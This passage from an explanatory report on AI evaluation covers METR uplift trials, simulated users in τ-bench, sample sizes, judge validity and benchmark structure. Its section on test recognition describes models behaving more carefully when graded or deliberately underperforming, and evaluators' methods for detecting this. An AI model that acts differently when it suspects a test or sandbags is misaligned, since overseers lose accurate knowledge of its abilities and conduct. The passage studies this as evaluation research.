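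The slowdown doesn't show that AI slows developers in general. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, so the developers knew a lot that the models didn't. In an earlier experiment, developers with AI finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very simple web server, which resembles many examples in a model's training data.

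### Newer models and missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time in both groups of developers:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

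In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.75 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 47.5%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

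METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them spent eight hours trying to make the same model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

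This is good evidence that a stronger model can help its users more, at least on a task where progress is easy to measure. It can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, part of Fable 5's advantage would just make up for the lost time. A slowdown seems unlikely given how much models have improved since 2025, but the design can't rule it out.

### Which improvement counts

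Uplift can differ a lot between users of the same tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model. Agents who didn't have it yet served as the comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices resolved 34% more. A company with mostly experienced staff would have gained much less from the same assistant.

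Speed is also only one possible outcome. A trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, shows how a model can improve people's work and leave them less able to do it themselves. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that had instructions to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then sat an exam without any AI. These are the results compared with the students who had no chatbot:

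| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both chatbots were very helpful when measured by practice scores, but the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores and the other made little difference to them. Both used the same underlying model, so instructions alone can change how much people learn.

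Using AI doesn't always weaken people's own skills. In the customer-support study, agents who had worked with the assistant stayed more productive than they had been before using it, even during outages, when it gave no suggestions. Perhaps they learned from its replies because they had to read and adapt them, whereas the students could copy an answer.

The right outcome to measure depends on why someone wants help. A tourist translating a menu doesn't need to learn the language, so speed and accuracy are enough. A medical student who asks a model to interpret a scan will one day have to interpret scans without it. Suppose one model gives her the correct diagnosis in ten seconds and another spends ten minutes asking what she can see. The first would do better in a trial that measured speed, but the second might do better if the trial tested her a month later.

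Employers may care more about how much the whole firm produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. When developers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review code, asked for revisions more often and left more comments. A trial that timed developers only until they finished writing the code would have missed this extra work.

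METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and asked separately about speed and about value to the workers, their teams or their managers. An analyst who can make twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times as fast, but the gain in value is far smaller if the directors only wanted two. The survey answers are still self-reports, which the first METR trial showed can be very wrong.

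### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow, so many researchers replace the people with a second language model. They give it a role, a goal such as returning a lamp, and facts such as an order number, and let it chat with the model under test. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark of customer service for airlines and shops, software then checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state, for example with the lamp marked as returned.

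The Oxford team tried this with its medical scenarios. Simulated patients talked to the same three chatbots in 300 conversations, and did much better than people:

| | Simulated patients | Real participants with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the best action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The inflated scores are a problem because simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. They predicted this only weakly for choosing an action, and not at all for naming conditions. The simulated results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

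Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once, whereas a real customer might begin by asking for help with "a return under Sarah".

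The researchers compared how often people and simulators did various things, using the formula

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates).

For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like a person, some of its habits improved but its overall similarity fell.

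τ-bench's automatic check had problems too. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistakes, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong order. But the check also can't distinguish a botched request from one that the agent correctly refused.

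Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that an average can hide such errors. They chose 18 shopping tasks so that a GPT-4o agent's success rate with simulated customers would average 50%. With people in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the gaps were larger on some tasks. Where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. The first difference is partly luck, because the researchers ran each task only five times, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the second difference.

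The choice of simulator also affected the score. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference that large could easily change which of two agents scored higher if their developers used different simulators. Simulation also hid differences between groups of real people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English but only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers matched the second group less well.

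Both studies of τ-bench mainly used a single agent, so they provide better evidence that simulators distort scores than that simulators misrank models. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. That would save much of the cost of testing with people, though the people would need to resemble the model's actual users.

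### Cost, delay and sample size

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark, and occupied four people for more than a year. Its organiser considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Developers can rerun a benchmark in a few hours when a new model comes out, but repeating a trial requires new participants or more time from the original ones.

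Four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. The Center for Global Development warns that a trial can take two years or longer, by which time the model may no longer be available. A developer can also update a model during a trial, so people who join late receive different help from those who joined early. Researchers can prevent this by using a fixed version, if the developer offers one, but their participants will then use an older version than the public does.

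Trials also need many participants to detect modest effects. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110. With 55 people in each group, one question per person and true success rates of 45% and 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 55 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 55) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 percentage points, almost twice the uplift itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point uplift, a trial would need about 1,560 people in each group. Comparing two models that both help is harder still if the difference between them is only a point or two.

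Better reporting would make it easier to combine small trials, and Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) have proposed 33 guidelines for designing and documenting them. The organiser of the laboratory trial suggests running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a second or third model is fairly cheap.

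## How can one check that a new measure captures the intended trait?

Trials with users are too slow to run on every model, so researchers keep proposing faster tests. Suppose a company creates a new test of helpfulness by collecting 200 requests from small-business owners, having each model answer them, and using a model judge to mark every answer good or bad. One model scores 70%.

A buyer who wants to rely on that score can check it by stating exactly what it is meant to show, listing other explanations for it, and looking for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is right.

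### State the claim

The claim comes first because, as with GSM8K, a score can support one claim well and another poorly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl on this point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or about a construct, which they can't. Their main example is GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions:

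| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The questions cover those subjects, and results hold up on similar questions |
| The model can answer scientific questions in general | Scores also predict results on other science tests, such as real graduate exams |
| The model reasons well in general | Scores also agree with other tests of reasoning, and don't just reflect knowledge or memory |

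The first claim is fairly easy to support. For the last claim, Salaudeen and colleagues found that the original GPQA paper had not compared its scores with other tests of reasoning or ruled out memorisation. They also want stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage should meet a stricter standard than one about puzzle games.

A claim about a construct also needs a definition of that construct. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues criticize researchers for often going straight from a broad idea to a dataset. Social scientists who measure concepts like democracy first write down what they mean by the concept and how it connects to what they can observe. For the small-business test, helpfulness might mean that the owner's problem is solved a month later.

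A written definition lets people argue about the idea without understanding the scoring software. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test for text that demeans social groups, where people with disabilities might point out that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational". Similarly, a shop owner might object that a definition of helpfulness ignores the hours they spend checking answers. Writing good definitions takes a lot of work, and *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) explores whether AI can help.

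### List rival explanations

For the small-business test, the list might look like this:

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards length or polish | Reword or pad the answers without changing the advice | Scores change |
| The judge overlooks the substance | Add one serious error to each answer | Scores barely change |
| The model has seen the requests before | Write new requests that are equally hard | Scores fall |
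| The score reflects general ability | Compare it with a general capability score | It adds nothing to predictions of how users fare |
| The model was lucky | Calculate the margin of error | The margin is larger than the gap between models |

The first two checks should be used together, because a judge that called every answer good would be perfectly consistent but would miss every difference in quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges. It counts a judge as valid only if its verdict stays the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality and changes when a small edit does. For example, the verdict should change if an edit moves the filing deadline in an answer about sales tax from April to August.

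A judge's agreement with people can't replace these checks. In the same study, predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often even if its verdicts didn't depend on whether the answers were right.

### The matrix of traits and methods

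*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a more systematic way to separate a trait from the method of measuring it. Every test combines a trait with a method, and scores can vary because of either. A researcher therefore measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and calculates the correlation between every pair of scores.

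One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently had more to do with how children rated each other in general than with courtesy.

The same approach works for language models. Suppose a model judge grades the answers of many models for reasoning and, separately, for helpfulness. Researchers also measure both traits by user outcomes. For reasoning, they count how many people solve unfamiliar puzzles with a model's help, and for helpfulness, how many people's own problems are solved a month later. These are invented results:

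| | Reasoning (judge) | Helpfulness (judge) | Reasoning (users) | Helpfulness (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (judge) | (0.90) | | | |
| Helpfulness (judge) | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning (users) | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.40) | |
| Helpfulness (users) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.40) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it.

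The two measures of helpfulness correlate at 0.30, while the judge's scores for two different traits correlate at 0.80. If the scores mainly reflected the traits, the first correlation would be higher than the second. The judge's scores therefore mostly reflect the method, perhaps because the judge gives higher scores to answers that sound thorough. The 0.30 is also barely higher than the two correlations of 0.25 between measures that share neither a trait nor a method.

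Part of the gap could come from noise in the user outcomes. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable measure can make the effect of the method look larger than it is. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.50.

The same correction raises the judge's 0.80 to 0.89, so a large gap remains. Good reasoners might really be more helpful, which would raise the correlation between the judge's two scores. But the corrected correlation between the traits in the user outcomes is only 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, so a real link between them probably explains only part of the 0.89. Marsh and colleagues (2026) updated the method to use correlations between the underlying variables instead of the raw scores.

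The methods should have as little in common as possible. Two model judges that both favour long answers are hardly separate methods, nor are a model judge and a quick user vote that both reward polish. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers on a new personality questionnaire with their answers on an established one. Agreement between two questionnaires is weak evidence, since a model might describe itself favourably on both. The paper also compared the models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour by people and model judges, which is a better check, and found that the two didn't match.

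The language of the questions can also be part of the method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) gives the example of a model that seems to understand Bengali idioms when questioned in English but not in Bengali.

When two measures of helpfulness disagree, the matrix doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be poor. Helpfulness may also be more than one trait, since a model could be good at quick answers but bad at advice that has to work for months.

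### Incremental validity

A new measure can also agree too closely with an old one. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other but at 0.29 to 0.48 with tests of mental alertness, so there was little sign that the test measured a separate ability.

A new test of helpfulness could have the same problem if it mostly measures general capability. Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves predictions based on the measures people already have. To estimate it, a researcher collects an outcome for many models, such as the share of users whose problems are solved, and fits

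outcome = a + b × general score + c × new score.

The researcher then compares how much of the variation in outcomes the general score explains alone and how much the two scores explain together. If *r<sub>g</sub>* and *r<sub>n</sub>* are the correlations of the general and new scores with the outcome, and *r* is the correlation between the scores, the share for both together is

(*r<sub>g</sub>*² + *r<sub>n</sub>*² − 2*r<sub>g</sub>r<sub>n</sub>r*) / (1 − *r*²).

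Suppose the general score correlates with the outcome at 0.6 and the new one at 0.5.

| Correlation between the two scores | General score alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 47% |

The new score correlates equally well with the outcome in both rows, but it adds predictive information only in the second.

Small improvements can be due to chance. With 20 models, adding a column of random numbers to the formula would raise the 36% by about 3.6 points on average. Researchers should therefore fit the formula on some models and test its predictions on others. A buyer choosing among five leading models also needs to know what the new score adds when models have similar capability.

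A new measure that adds nothing to the old one gives no reason to think it captures a separate trait, though it may still be accurate and may cost less to run.

### How much of a score is luck

The model in the example scored 70% on 200 requests. If the items are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

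Suppose a second model scores 64% on the same requests. If the models had answered separate sets of requests, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 9 points. Because they answered the same ones, a tester can look only at the requests where one succeeded and the other failed. If only the first model succeeded on 22 requests and only the second on 10, the margin falls to about 5.5 points, and the lead is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

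Similar items increase the uncertainty. If the 200 requests come from 40 owners with five requests each, and success on requests from the same owner correlates at 0.5, the sample carries only as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent requests. The margin on the 70% score rises to 11 points.

The precision of the correlations in the matrix also depends on the number of models. With 20 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.16 to 0.66, and the interval for 0.80 runs from 0.55 to 0.92. With 100 models, the intervals narrow to 0.11 to 0.47 and 0.72 to 0.86.

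### What goes into a benchmark total

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden links between questions in a much larger collection. They analysed 4,287 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks with about 20,000 questions in all. They were worried about structural confounding, in which a total score mixes general ability, skills specific to one benchmark, overlapping questions and quirks of the test in unknown proportions.

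Their preferred analysis gives each model one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. In simplified form,

P(correct) = σ(a × general ability + c × benchmark ability − difficulty),

where σ is the usual S-shaped function. Suppose a and c are 1 and the difficulty is 0. A model with a general ability of 1 and a benchmark ability of 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. So does a model with those two values reversed. On a different benchmark where neither has any special ability, the first model still gets 73% but the second gets 50%. The original benchmark's total can't distinguish them.

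To find overlapping questions, the researchers looked for links between results that the two abilities did not explain. Once an analyst knows a model's two abilities, its success on one question should give no further information about its success on another. If two questions' results are still linked, the questions may be near-duplicates, or they may share an answer format that some models can't handle. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis on 400 random samples of questions and compared six possible structures, and unexplained links remained in all of them. The analysis can identify the linked questions, but someone has to read them to find out why they are linked.

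They also randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks. Their preferred structure then fit only slightly worse, so grouping questions by benchmark explains only part of what they have in common.

When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability, the new order correlated at 0.86 with the original. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard's top positions are very sensitive to noise. However, some models may have fallen because they were specialists, since the new ranking ignores real skills that matter on only one benchmark. The estimates also depend on a model's size and who submitted it, not only on its answers.

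The data end in March 2025 and include many variants of the same few models. This kind of analysis is also known to exaggerate general factors in human data, and nobody has checked whether it does so for language models.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users. Trying harder won't help it solve a logic puzzle beyond its ability, but it can easily be more careful or candid than usual when graded. It could also deliberately underperform, making an ability look weaker than it is. The problem grows with capability because stronger models are better at noticing signs of a test, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy request.

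Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models writing in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise a test, since a model can recognise one without writing that down.

Evaluators try to make tests more like ordinary use, for example by basing them on real requests and working software. They can also compare two versions of the same task. Suppose a model that can't fix a program admits this in 90% of tidy test cases, but in only 70% of the same cases when they include typos, real file names and some unrelated chat. The 20-point gap may be a sign that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, though the evaluator must also check that the messier version isn't harder. Some researchers suppress activity inside the model that seems linked to recognising tests, and see whether its behaviour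 changes.

### When developers train towards the measure

Even a measure that passes these checks can lose its validity once developers train towards it, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to "teaching to the test" in schools. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for example, extra training on Arena data doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but improved little else.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern across many models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check. They compared models with and without a chat template, which usually means that developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Models with a template were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval but 0.22 units lower in general ability. For comparison, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 1.05 units in general ability. Models with a template also tended to be lower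 on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. The training may well have made them better at following instructions, but it would be a mistake to treat their higher IFEval scores as a sign of better reasoning. These results are only associations, because the models also differed in other ways.

Private or new test items won't help if developers have learned what the judge likes, so evaluators also need to keep checking the score against an outcome that nobody trains on. If average scores on the small-business test rose from 70% to 90% in a year while the share of owners whose problems were solved rose only from 52% to 53%, the test would no longer be measuring helpfulness. Following up with a few hundred owners each year would be enough to detect a gap that large.
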